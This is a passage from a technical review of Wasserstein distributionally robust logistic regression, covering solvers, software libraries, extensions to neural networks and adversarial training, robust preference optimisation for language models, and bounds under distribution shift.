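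Step 1 requires most of the computation, and the paper offers three solvers for it: accelerated projected gradient descent for well-conditioned data, coordinate minimisation for data with far more features than samples, and an active-set conjugate gradient method for ill-conditioned data.

Li, Huang and So prove that the iterates converge to a solution when σ is constant. The objective at the average of the first K iterates exceeds the optimum by at most a constant divided by K, so ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many iterations. The proof requires σ to be more than 2.73 times the Lipschitz constant of the smooth part's gradient, a threshold of about 0.68/N here.

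This theorem does not cover the version with the best running times, because that version raises σ by 5% in every iteration. A growing σ also makes the steps smaller, so in principle the iterates could stall before reaching the optimum. The tests showed no sign of this, and the method reached more accurate solutions than the general solver every time. Whether the method converges faster than 1/K in theory was left open.

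### Measured speed

The table shows some of the running times. The synthetic data have normally distributed features, and the Adult data are census records from the UCI repository.

| Data | Samples | Features | General solver | First-order method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 10 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s | 44 |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 100 | 19 s | 0.38 s | 51 |
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 100 | 1,165 s | 1.4 s | 852 |
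| Adult | 1,605 | 123 | 26 s | 2.9 s | 9 |
| Adult | 11,220 | 123 | 414 s | 4.7 s | 88 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 123 | 2,993 s | 7.1 s | 423 |

The ratios for small problems mean little because the general solver took 2.4 seconds even for 10 samples with 3 features, and most of that time must be overhead.

The synthetic problems are also easier than they look. They use κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, which lets the adversary flip a tenth of the labels. In the limit of many samples, the optimal weight vector has a length of only about 0.02, compared with 1 for the true one, so an iterative method that starts near zero would have little distance to cover. The Adult results are better evidence, and they still favour the first-order method. From the smallest to the largest set, the number of samples grows by a factor of 20, the general solver's time by a factor of 117 and the first-order method's time by a factor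 of 2.4.

Speed matters most for tuning. Trying 20 radii and 5 values of κ with fivefold cross-validation takes 500 training runs. At the speeds for the largest Adult set, the runs would take about an hour with the first-order method and 17 days with the general solver.

Li, Huang and So also used their method to compare the robust model's accuracy with that of regularised logistic regression on ten tasks, two from the Adult data and eight pairs of MNIST digits. They chose ε = 0.3 and κ = 7 by cross-validation. The robust model was more accurate on all ten tasks, by 0.06 to 0.36 percentage points. They do not mention tuning the regularised model's ε separately, so some of this small advantage may come from tuning.

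### Other exact methods and data compression

For support vector machines, the hinge loss makes each sample's contribution a maximum of three linear functions of β and λ:

max(0, 1 − m_i, 1 + m_i − λκ).

Incremental projection methods suit this problem because they process one sample (or a small batch) at a time. Each update takes a step that lowers that sample's contribution to the objective, then projects (β, λ) back onto the region where ‖β‖* ≤ λ. For the Euclidean norm, the projection has an explicit formula. If ‖β‖₂ is larger than |λ|, the new λ is (‖β‖₂ + λ)/2, and β is scaled down to that length. For example, β = (3, 4) and λ = 1 become β = (1.8, 2.4) and λ = 3.

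One step on a single sample takes work proportional to n, regardless of the number of samples. The method updates λ along with β, so it needs no outer search over λ. But plain subgradient steps must shrink over time, so high accuracy takes many passes through the data. When Li, Huang and So tested their method on the logistic inner problem, a projected subgradient method was among the alternatives that converged much more slowly.

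Bounded features call for a different kind of method, such as the decomposition algorithm of Luo and Mehrotra described earlier. Li, Huang and So remark that such methods "tend to suffer a large computational burden". The remark is fair, since training on 100 samples can take minutes. But their own method cannot handle bounded features at all, so the two are hardly competitors. (Categorical features need constraint generation.)

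*Coresets for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2022) proposes shrinking the data before training, for Wasserstein models in general. It replaces the data with a coreset, a small weighted subset of the samples on which the objective is close to its full-data value for every candidate model. Duality makes this workable because, for a fixed λ, the worst-case loss is λε plus an average of one term per sample. A subset that preserves this average for all relevant β and λ also preserves the worst-case loss, and any solver can then train the model on it.

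Choosing the subset at random is risky when κ is finite, because at small radii the extra loss can depend on the largest margin in the training set, and a random subset will usually leave out the sample with that margin. Coresets help only when N is large, whereas the robust model is most useful when samples are scarce. Coresets are therefore best suited to large data sets with unreliable labels, where robustness is still useful.

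### The shrinkage-path heuristic

All of these methods solve the problem for one radius at a time. In *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) solve it only at the two extremes. At radius zero, the solution minimises the average loss on the samples, and at radius infinity it minimises the loss at the single worst data point. They then use cross-validation to choose a point on the straight line between these two solutions.

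The heuristic saves computation when tuning the radius, because the line does not depend on the radius. In one experiment, fivefold cross-validation over 31 radii requires solving 155 robust problems. The heuristic instead requires one worst-point problem and an ordinary training run for each fold, plus a final run on all the data.

The best point on the line is an exact solution when the radius is zero or is at least the Wasserstein distance from the empirical distribution to the worst-case distribution at infinite radius. Between these radii, the true solutions usually follow a curve, because the robust problem shrinks some directions of the solution faster than others, while the heuristic moves all of them by the same proportion. For a loss that is quadratic over the relevant range, Meng and colleagues show that the heuristic's error is zero when the data vary equally in all directions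 and grows as the variation becomes more uneven.

They tested the heuristic on two planning problems and measured how much of the robust model's improvement over ordinary training it kept on new data:

| Problem | Training samples | Share of the improvement kept | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for 8 to 20 items | 15 | 85% to 110% | about 1,000 times |
| Scheduling 8 to 20 appointments | 10 | 45% to 70% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

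The share can exceed 100% because the robust model's radius comes from cross-validation on very few samples and the heuristic is not designed to reproduce the robust solution at a given radius.

Neither test involves logistic regression, and the heuristic is poorly suited to it. For any β and x, at least one of the two labels has a log-loss of log 2 or more, so the worst-point solution is β = 0. The line between this solution and the ordinary one therefore consists of the ordinary weights multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Every point on it except zero predicts the same labels as plain logistic regression, so the accuracy is the same. Shrinking the weights only moves the predicted probabilities closer to 1/2. On separable data there is no line, because the ordinary weights do not exist.

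The theoretical guarantee does not help much either. For unrestricted features, trusted labels and Euclidean distances, the heuristic's worst-case log-loss exceeds the optimum by at most

ε(1 − ε/r)‖β₀‖₂ for ε up to r,

where β₀ is the vector of ordinary weights and r is the average length of the feature vectors. But β₀ itself, with no shrinkage at all, is already within ε‖β₀‖₂ of the optimum. With r = 3 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee improves on this by about 3%. Meng and colleagues say themselves that the heuristic is unnecessary when the features are unrestricted, since the robust problem is then easy to solve. It is more interesting for losses and supports that have no convex reformulation.

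### Software

When the labels are trusted (κ = ∞), any logistic regression package that penalises the chosen norm, rather than its square, solves the exact problem. For finite κ, two Python libraries are available, but their defaults differ from the 2015 model in ways that are easy to miss.

*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the library dro, which combines 14 types of ambiguity set with linear models, kernel methods, tree ensembles and neural networks. The sets include Wasserstein balls, Kullback-Leibler and other divergence balls, sets based on kernel distances, and several hybrids. For linear and kernel classifiers with the log-loss or the hinge loss, the library solves the exact problem by passing a convex program to a standard solver. It uses approximate methods for tree ensembles and neural networks. For linear models, it can also compute an approximate worst-case distribution,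 using the construction from the 2019 paper.

One of the library's variants, robust satisficing, replaces the radius with a target for the average loss, such as 1.2 times the lowest achievable training loss. It chooses the weights whose expected loss rises above the target most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. For logistic regression with trusted labels, these are the weights with the smallest ‖β‖* among those whose average log-loss meets the target.

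The dro library defines the distance between labels as κ|y − y′|, without the factor 1/2 in the 2015 model. Flipping a label from −1 to +1 therefore adds 2κ to the distance, and κ = 1 in the 2015 experiments corresponds to κ = 0.5 in dro. Liu and colleagues write that κ = 0 means labels cannot change, but in their printed formula κ = 0 would let labels flip without adding any distance. The library's advertised speed-ups of 10 to more than 1,000 times come from seven other ambiguity sets; the published timings do not include the plain Wasserstein ball.

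The second library, skwdro, takes a different approach. Vincent, Azizian and colleagues (2024), in *skwdro*, wanted a method that works for any model written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The obstacle is the search for the worst point near each sample, which has no simple solution for most models. They replace this maximum by a smooth average over random points ζ drawn from a normal distribution around the sample ξ_i:

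λε + (τ/N) Σ log E[exp((loss(ζ) − λ c(ξ_i, ζ))/τ)].

Here c is the transport cost and τ controls the smoothing. Points whose loss is still high after the transport penalty is subtracted dominate the average, and more so as τ shrinks. The library estimates the expectation from a few random points, shifts them towards higher loss to reduce the noise, and minimises the result by stochastic gradient descent.

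The norm penalty in the 2015 model arises because the exact inner maximum is infinite whenever λ < ‖β‖*. With this smoothing, the expression stays finite there, because the normal distribution gives almost no probability to very distant points. How closely the trained weights match the exact ones therefore depends on τ and on the spread of the random points. The library sets both automatically unless the user chooses them.

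According to the skwdro documentation, the library's logistic regression uses the smoothed method by default, with 10 random points per sample and a radius of 0.01. The default transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance, so the ball is of type 2. The radius of 0.01 limits the average squared distance, so it corresponds to a radius of 0.1 in the notation used here.

Users can select an exact solver instead, but in skwdro's source code this option fixes κ at 1,000 and ignores the chosen transport cost. If no feature vector has a norm above 1,000, the resulting model is ordinary regularised logistic regression. To train with a smaller κ, users must call the underlying solver directly, which accepts κ as an argument according to skwdro's *Solvers* page.

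## Extension to neural networks

A neural network replaces the linear score β·x with a nonlinear score h(x). Each of its k layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_j, and every layer but the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry of the result. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z). The margin of a sample becomes y h(x), and the loss is still the log-loss of the margin. The robust training problem therefore has the same form as before, but its worst case is much harder to compute.

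### Why the 2015 reformulation fails

Duality still holds for a neural network with a continuous loss, so the worst-case loss is the minimum over λ of λε plus an average of one maximum per sample. However, the loss is not convex in the weights, so training may stop at a local minimum, as it may for any network. The loss is also not convex in the features, and the 2015 paper needed that convexity to remove the maximum over the features. A network can be steep over a short stretch and flat everywhere else, in which case the adversary can raise the loss by much less than the network's Lipschitz constant suggests.

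With trusted labels, adding ε times the score's Lipschitz constant to the training loss gives the exact worst-case expected loss for a linear model, but it can greatly overestimate it for a neural network. Take the network h(x) = 3 tanh(10x), with one feature, and a single training sample (1, +1), on which the log-loss is 0.05. The score h has Lipschitz constant 30, but it is nearly flat more than 0.2 away from x = 0. For ε = 0.1, the worst case moves about 8% of the mass to x = −0.19, which raises the expected loss to 0.29, whereas the Lipschitz formula gives 3.05.

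Even this overestimate is hard to compute for larger networks. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with two layers and ReLU activations.

### Bounding the worst case with layer norms

In their 2019 paper, they therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound that is easy to compute. Suppose two inputs to a layer differ by a vector v. After multiplication by W they differ by Wv, whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of v. Here ‖W‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. With Euclidean distances it is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. The usual activations have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and do not enlarge the difference. Applying this layer by layer gives

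|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖ ‖x − x′‖,

and therefore, with trusted labels,

worst-case loss ≤ average log-loss + ε ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖.

A network with one layer is a linear model. The operator norm of its single row of weights is ‖β‖*, and the right-hand side is the regularised logistic regression objective.

For finite κ, the 2019 theorem replaces the product of norms with the larger of that product and c/κ, where c is at least twice the largest score that any network in the class can give to any input. If the scores have no upper limit, c is infinite and the bound is useless. For the log-loss, flipping a label adds exactly the margin to the loss, so c can instead be the largest margin in the training set. The bound then has the same form as the small-radius formula for linear models, with the product of norms in place of ‖β‖*.

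The product of the layer norms is not convex in the weights. For trusted labels, the paper also proposes a convex penalty, ε̄ times the sum of the layer norms. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product is at most the k-th power of the average norm. The paper then claims that this power can be replaced by a plain sum with some coefficient ε̄. This step is doubtful because, when the loss is non-convex, limiting the sum need not give the same solution as penalising it with any coefficient. The stated result, that the penalised optimum is an upper bound on the optimal worst-case loss for some ε̄, is true but not very informative for the log-loss. A large enough ε̄ makes all the weights zero, which gives a loss of log 2, and log 2 is always an upper bound on the optimal worst-case loss.

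Penalizing the sum of the layers' norms also has a different effect from penalizing their product. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing another's by 10 changes neither a ReLU network's output nor the product of its norms. Training can therefore rescale the layers without affecting the fit, and the sum is lowest when their norms are equal. In a network with k layers, the sum is then k times the k-th root of the product, so doubling the Lipschitz bound of a ten-layer network raises the sum by only 7%.

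### The AlexNet test

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested these penalties on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the same 20-object task as in their linear experiment. They took AlexNet, already trained on other images, replaced its last layer and trained only the new one. The table gives the mean average precision on the test half of the data.

| Penalty on the last layer | Mean average precision |
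|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 71.2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 70.9 |
| Largest absolute column sum | 70.7 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 70.6 |
| Largest absolute row sum | 70.4 |

The spectral norm and the two largest-sum norms are the penalties with a robust interpretation. The paper says that the spectral penalty "consistently outperforms almost all other methods". The spectral penalty has the best score on 10 of the 20 kinds of object and the worst on 6, and it beats the ordinary squared penalty on 11. More than half of its average lead over the squared penalty comes from a single kind of object. The results come from one split of the data.

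The penalty that scored best may not have been the spectral norm. The training algorithm shrinks the weight matrix after each gradient step, and for the spectral norm this should lower only the largest singular values. The printed formula subtracts the same amount from all of them, which is the correct step for the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. With singular values 3 and 1 and a step of 1, the correct result for the spectral norm is 2 and 1, but the formula gives 2 and 0. If the code followed the formula, the best score came from the nuclear norm. That penalty also gives an upper bound on the worst case, since the sum of the singular values is at least the largest one, but the bound is looser.

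The experiment is a multi-label logistic regression on fixed features. It is of historical interest, but it does not test the product of norms because only one layer was trained.

### How loose the product is

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it amplifies most onto the direction the next layer amplifies most, and the activations pass the result through unchanged. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a two-layer ReLU network that computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. The bound is loose here because it doesn't account for the two hidden units never being active together.

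Such factors multiply with depth. In a wide ReLU network with square layers and the usual random starting weights (variance 2/n for n units per layer), each hidden layer has a spectral norm of about 2.8. The gradient of the score nevertheless keeps roughly the same length from layer to layer, because half of the units are inactive and the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. With ten hidden layers, the product of the norms is about 33,000 times larger than the gradient at a typical input. The gap may be smaller in a trained network, because the true Lipschitz constant can be larger than a typical gradient and a penalty will shrink the product during training. Still, a bound this loose cannot give ε a literal meaning, and the product is at best a sensible regulariser with a coefficient to tune.

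### A penalty in place of the ball

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided Lipschitz constants by giving up the choice of radius. They fix a price γ for moving the features and train on

minimise (1/N) Σ max over x of [loss(x, y_i) − γ‖x − x_i‖₂²].

Labels cannot change. The penalty coefficient γ is the dual multiplier λ, held constant, and the squared distance corresponds to a type-2 Wasserstein ball.

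The squared distance makes the inner maximum tractable. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the features has Lipschitz constant L, called the smoothness constant. Along any line, the loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of 2γ. If 2γ exceeds L, the difference is concave, with a single maximum that gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues require γ to be at least L, which also covers penalties that use half the squared distance. For logistic regression, L is ‖β‖₂²/4.

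Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a training sample (x_i, y_i).
2. Start at x_i and take a few gradient steps, 15 in their experiments, that increase the loss minus the penalty.
3. Update the network's weights with the gradient of the ordinary loss at the point reached.

The update can treat the best point as fixed when the weights change, because at a maximum the point's movement has no first-order effect. Sinha and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Training with this method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

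For the four samples used earlier, with β = 2 and margins of 1, 4, 2 and −0.5, the inner step at γ = 4 moves the samples by 0.075, 0.005, 0.031 and 0.175, respectively. The misclassified sample moves farthest because the loss is steepest there. The radius of the type-2 ball is an output of the method and equals the root mean square of these distances, here 0.097. The perturbed samples lie on the boundary of this ball, and their average loss of 0.429 is the worst-case loss over it.

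### The certificate and its gaps

By duality, any γ gives an upper bound at any radius:

worst-case loss ≤ γε² + average of the per-sample maxima.

In the example, the bound from γ = 4 is 0.431 at ε = 0.1, which matches the exact worst case to three decimals. At ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.551, compared with an exact value of 0.513. The bound is tight at the radius the perturbed samples reach and loosens away from it.

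Sinha and colleagues extend the bound to a ball around the true distribution by adding an error term of order 1/√N. This term depends on the complexity of the network, and they concede that it may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. They omit it from their plots of the certificate. They also describe a more useful option, which is to evaluate the bound on a test set. The bound then limits the average loss on those particular samples under perturbation.

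A second gap is that the bound requires the true inner maximum, which gradient ascent reliably finds only when the problem is concave. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues report concavity for 98% of the training images. They describe the check as approximate, since it measures the curvature at each training point and the loss may curve more sharply a short distance away. If ascent stops at a lower peak for any image, the computed value for that image is too small, and the average is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

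### Experiments, and the limit to small perturbations

Their first experiment used two normally distributed features and labelled each point by whether it lay inside or outside a circle. They removed the points near the circle to leave a gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were inside, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap. Training a small network with the penalty method placed the boundary farther out than ordinary training or a simple adversarial method did. The boundary was nearly circular with a smooth activation but uneven with ReLU, which fits the theory, because ReLU has a corner and therefore no smoothness constant.

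Experiments on MNIST compared the penalty method with ordinary training and three adversarial methods, all at the same average perturbation size. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under attacks that used gradient ascent to find harmful perturbations, all the adversarial methods did better than ordinary training. The penalty method did best when the perturbations were too small to see, but worse than the others when they were large.

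This limit arises because, at the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ times the displacement. If γ is at least L/2, no sample moves farther than the steepest slope of the loss divided by L. For logistic regression this distance is 4/‖β‖₂, enough to change the margin by 4, which is a large change. A deep network's slope can rise from almost zero to its maximum over a tiny distance, so L is large compared with the slope and the guarantee covers only short moves. A smaller γ allows longer moves but makes the method a heuristic, like competing methods.

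The activation does not have to be smooth. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, add Gaussian noise to the input and average the loss over the noise. If the loss lies between 0 and B and the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most 2B/σ², whatever the activations. The log-loss qualifies only if something keeps it bounded. The guarantee still covers only small moves, because averaging also limits the slope to about 0.4B/σ, and with a smoothness constant of 2B/σ² no sample moves farther than a fifth of σ.

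Yang and colleagues also prove that, at a given radius, the worst-case loss with noise is never higher than without it. The comparison is biased in favor of noise because their definition counts the noise as part of the distance from the original data. For an image with 784 pixels and σ = 0.1, the noise alone shifts the image by about 2.8, which leaves the adversary less of the allowed distance.

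### Moving every point by at most α

Most practical defences use a fixed limit per input. Adversarial training minimises

(1/N) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of loss(x_i + δ, y_i).

This is exactly the worst-case loss over a type-∞ Wasserstein ball of radius α with labels held fixed. Each unit of probability mass may move by up to α however far the rest moves, so the adversary has no shared budget to allocate and gains nothing by splitting a sample's mass between several points. Birrell and Shen describe the same set with a transport cost that is zero up to distance α and infinite beyond it.

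For logistic regression the maximum has a formula. A move of length α lowers the margin by at most α‖β‖*, and the log-loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst-case loss of a sample is

log(1 + exp(−y β·x + α‖β‖*)).

The norm now appears inside the loss, but the expression is still convex in β because log(1 + exp(z)) is convex and increasing in z. On the four samples, with β = 2 and α = 0.1, every margin falls by 0.2 and the average loss rises from 0.358 to 0.412. The type-1 ball of the same radius gives 0.558, since it lets the adversary move a small share of the probability mass very far. A type-∞ ball lies inside the type-2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the type-1 ball. A certificate for either of the larger balls therefore also holds against the bounded moves used in adversarial training, but training against those moves gives no guarantee over the larger balls.

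The placement of the norm changes the trained weights too. At β = 0, the log-loss has slope −1/2 in the margin, and this factor now multiplies the norm term as well as the data term. Zero weights are therefore optimal exactly when α ≥ ‖(1/N) Σ y_i x_i‖, twice the threshold for regularised logistic regression. For the samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1), the threshold is α = 1. Below this value β grows without limit and above it β is zero, whereas the type-1 model lowers β smoothly to zero as its radius grows. Data sets with overlapping classes do not produce such a jump, but the example shows that adversarial training does little to limit the model's confidence when the classes are far apart compared with α.

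For a network, the maximum over δ has no formula. The fast gradient sign method approximates the loss by its tangent and moves every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the exact worst move under the ℓ∞ norm. The projected gradient method takes several smaller steps and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Sinha and colleagues point out that such methods may miss the worst perturbation, and that finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The loss computed in training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a product of layer norms gives an upper bound.

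### Small radii and reweighting

When the radius is small, one can skip the search and use gradients. The earlier approximation for type-p balls with p above 1 carries over to networks, with the dual norm of each sample's loss gradient in place of u_i‖β‖*:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ε (average of ‖gradient_i‖*^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The estimate can be computed with one pass of backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. For the four samples and a type-∞ ball of radius 0.1, it gives an increase of 0.051, compared with the exact 0.054. Xingjian Bai and colleagues used this sensitivity analysis in 2023 to design attacks on image classifiers that move some images farther than others, and to estimate accuracy under such attacks. Their attacks include the fast gradient and projected gradient methods as special cases. Estimates of this kind are accurate as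 the radius tends to zero, but they are not bounds at any fixed radius.

Birrell and Shen proved finite-sample guarantees in 2026 for two variants of adversarial training. In one, a perturbed input may go beyond α at a cost that grows with the excess, which earlier experiments had found to improve robustness. The other variant measures the distance between distributions in two steps, a reweighting of the samples followed by transport. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the reweighting, the worst-case loss at radius r is the minimum over λ of

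λr + λ log(average of exp(ℓ_i/λ)),

where ℓ_i is the highest loss that sample i can reach after subtracting λ times the transport cost. The exponential gives more weight to the samples with the highest perturbed losses.

For the four samples with α = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the worst-case loss rises from 0.412 to 0.608, mainly because the weight of the misclassified sample grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Reweighting can cover sampling error as well as attacks. The guarantee for this variant has the same form as the result for transport alone described earlier, but it applies only to classification and needs enough training samples from every class.

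### Robustness of in-context learning

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study how well this works when the tasks differ from the expected ones. Their tasks are linear regressions, each with its own weight vector, and the Wasserstein ball contains distributions over these vectors. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reduced to one layer of linear attention. For a type-2 ball of radius ε, d features, attention heads of dimension m and N examples in the prompt, they prove

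worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ε√(d/m) + C₂ε²/√N + a term of order 1/N.

From this they conclude that the largest safe radius grows like √m, and that the number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows like ε².

The dependence on the head dimension m is questionable. Zhang and colleagues checked the main derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the factor √(d/m) enters through a condition on a constant that measures the model's sensitivity. They also state in a lemma that the trained model performs ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) on the examples in the prompt. Models that do this make identical predictions whatever their head dimension, so they have the same worst-case risk. For such models, the constant would have to grow like √m, which cancels the dependence on m.

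Their simulations show the predicted pattern. Over head dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the safe radius grew as the head dimension to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5, perhaps because the smaller models fell short of exact ridge regression. For 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, the paper claims only qualitative agreement, and it finds that robustness means little unless a model can learn from its prompt. The title overstates the result, which is about shifted regression tasks.

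### Preference training of language models

The closest return to the 2015 model is in a method that adjusts language models to human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one a⁺ and a rejected one a⁻. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives to a response and π_ref(a) the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this stage. DPO defines the margin

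m = b [log(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻))]

with a scaling parameter b, and minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−m)). This is the log-loss.

For a simple class of models the match is complete. Suppose the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(a)), where ψ(a) is a fixed feature vector and only θ is trained, and suppose the reference model has the same form with parameters θ_ref. The normalising constants cancel, and the margin becomes

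m = b(θ − θ_ref)·(ψ(a⁺) − ψ(a⁻)).

So DPO is logistic regression without an intercept, on differences between feature vectors, with weights b(θ − θ_ref). If the preferences are trusted and the adversary can move these differences freely within a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the 2015 result adds the term εb‖θ − θ_ref‖* to the loss, which penalizes distance from the reference model.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) introduced Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler versions of DPO because the people who use a model may have different preferences from those who supplied the training data. Their ambiguity set covers the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. For the simple class of models above, they prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4), so halving this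 bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. They train real language models, for which the problem is not convex, with gradient methods that approximate the worst case.

Xu and colleagues tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A separate scoring model generated the training preferences, and the evaluation used different scoring criteria. They report that both robust versions of DPO did better than plain DPO when the criteria changed. This is a controlled test of preference shift, but a shift between automatic scores may not resemble a shift between groups of people.

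Later work divides the uncertainty into parts. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use separate radii for shifts between groups of users, shifts in the prompts and errors in the preferences. For the preferences, the adversary may flip a share r of the label on every pair. The worst-case loss of a pair is therefore

log(1 + exp(−m)) + r max(0, m).

The second term resembles the label-uncertainty term of the 2015 model, but here each pair has its own budget, so the adversary cannot concentrate the budget on the pairs with the largest margins. This is a more plausible model of labelling errors than one in which only the clearest cases are wrong. With r = 0.1, the loss of a single pair is lowest at m = log 9, where the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.9. For positive margins, the loss is the same as in label smoothing, an older technique of training on a mixture of both labels.

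For the prompts, Jian and Yang perturb the embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and penalize the distance moved, as in the penalty method. A perturbed embedding need not correspond to any text, just as a categorical feature moved to a value between two categories corresponds to neither. They prove a convergence rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, and report results at least competitive with earlier robust versions of DPO.

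Researchers disagree about which part of the data to treat as uncertain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) places a chi-squared ball, another divergence ball, around the preference probabilities alone. It argues that human preferences stay noisy however much data one collects, while the prompts and responses are reliable. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses changes in the prompts with a total variation ball. A survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares all such methods to robust control, with shifted preference data in place of a system that behaves differently from its model.

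A Wasserstein ball has an advantage here only if distances between embeddings reflect how people's preferences vary. If two prompts with similar embeddings call for very different answers, the adversary can move a lot of probability between them without leaving the ball, and training becomes needlessly cautious. If the adversary can change only the labels, there is no such geometry to use. With two possible labels a fixed distance apart, a Wasserstein ball only limits the share of flipped labels, as a total variation ball does.

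## Guarantees when the test data come from a different distribution

A hospital may train a classifier on last year's patients and use it on next year's, or on patients in another city. The training samples then misrepresent the test distribution, both because there are only N of them and because they come from a different population. A single Wasserstein ball can allow for both problems, but increasing N shrinks only the part of its radius that covers sampling error, not the part that covers the shift.

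### Adding the two distances

Suppose the source distribution, which produced the training data, lies within Wasserstein distance ε₁ of the empirical distribution, and the test distribution lies within ε₂ of the source. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the empirical distribution contains the test distribution. For any β, the worst-case loss over this ball is therefore an upper bound on the test loss.

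Taken literally, this rule gives useless radii. In the 2015 simulation with 1,000 samples, a ball large enough to contain even the source distribution already gives zero weights. Fortunately the ball does not have to contain either distribution. With trusted labels (infinite κ), the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem gives, for every β,

test loss ≤ source loss + ε₂‖β‖*.

If ε₁ is just large enough for average log-loss + ε₁‖β‖* to bound the source loss, then

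test loss ≤ average log-loss + (ε₁ + ε₂)‖β‖*.

An ε₁ of order 1/√N is enough to cover sampling error. In the 2015 simulation, about 0.003 was enough with 1,000 samples, so a shift of 0.05 would account for nearly all of the radius.

The bound allows no change in the share of positive labels when κ is infinite. If a disease becomes more common and the share rises from 10% to 15%, κ must be finite, and the distance is then at least 0.05κ. With a finite κ, the factor ‖β‖* in the first inequality becomes the larger of ‖β‖* and M/κ, where M is the largest absolute margin that β gives to any possible data point. The factor is still ‖β‖* if no feature vector is longer than κ.

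### What ordinary training already guarantees

The first inequality holds for every β, however it was fitted, so ordinary logistic regression also has a guarantee under distribution shift as long as its weights are finite.

To see what robust training adds, leave sampling error aside and let β_T be the weights with the lowest test loss. Ordinary training finds the weights β_O with the lowest source loss. Applying the inequality once to β_O and once, in the other direction, to β_T gives

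test loss of β_O ≤ test loss of β_T + ε₂(‖β_O‖* + ‖β_T‖*).

Robust training with radius ε₂ finds the weights β_R that minimise source loss + ε₂‖β‖*. This sum is no larger at β_R than at β_T, so

test loss of β_R ≤ test loss of β_T + 2ε₂‖β_T‖*.

The bound no longer depends on the norm of the fitted weights, which makes it much tighter when ordinary training produces huge weights. On separable data, the bound becomes finite instead of infinite. When β_O and β_T have similar norms, the two bounds are about equal.

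A small example shows when robust weights do better. A single feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the label agrees with it 90% of the time. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives β = log 9 ≈ 2.2, and robust training with radius 0.1 and trusted labels gives β = log 4 ≈ 1.4. Every shifted distribution in the table is at Wasserstein distance 0.1 from the source.

| Shift | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, robust |
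|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.362 |
| Every feature value moves 0.1 towards zero | 0.327 | 0.377 |
| 5% of the samples, all with matching labels, change the sign of their feature | 0.435 | 0.431 |
| 1% of the samples, all with matching labels, have a feature value that is off by 10 in the harmful direction | 0.522 | 0.484 |
| Supremum over the ball | 0.545 | 0.500 |

Robust training is clearly worse than ordinary training when all the values drift slightly, but better when a few values are badly wrong, as after a mistake with units. A user who expects slight drift but no large errors has little reason to use a type-1 ball.

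### Finite-sample theorems

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, add sampling error to this picture. They assume that the data lie in a bounded set, that the loss stays between 0 and B, and that every candidate model's loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. For ordinary training, the test loss then exceeds the lowest achievable test loss, with probability at least 1 − η, by at most

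Lε₂ + (lowest source loss − lowest test loss) + 24C/√N + 2B√(log(2/η)/(2N)),

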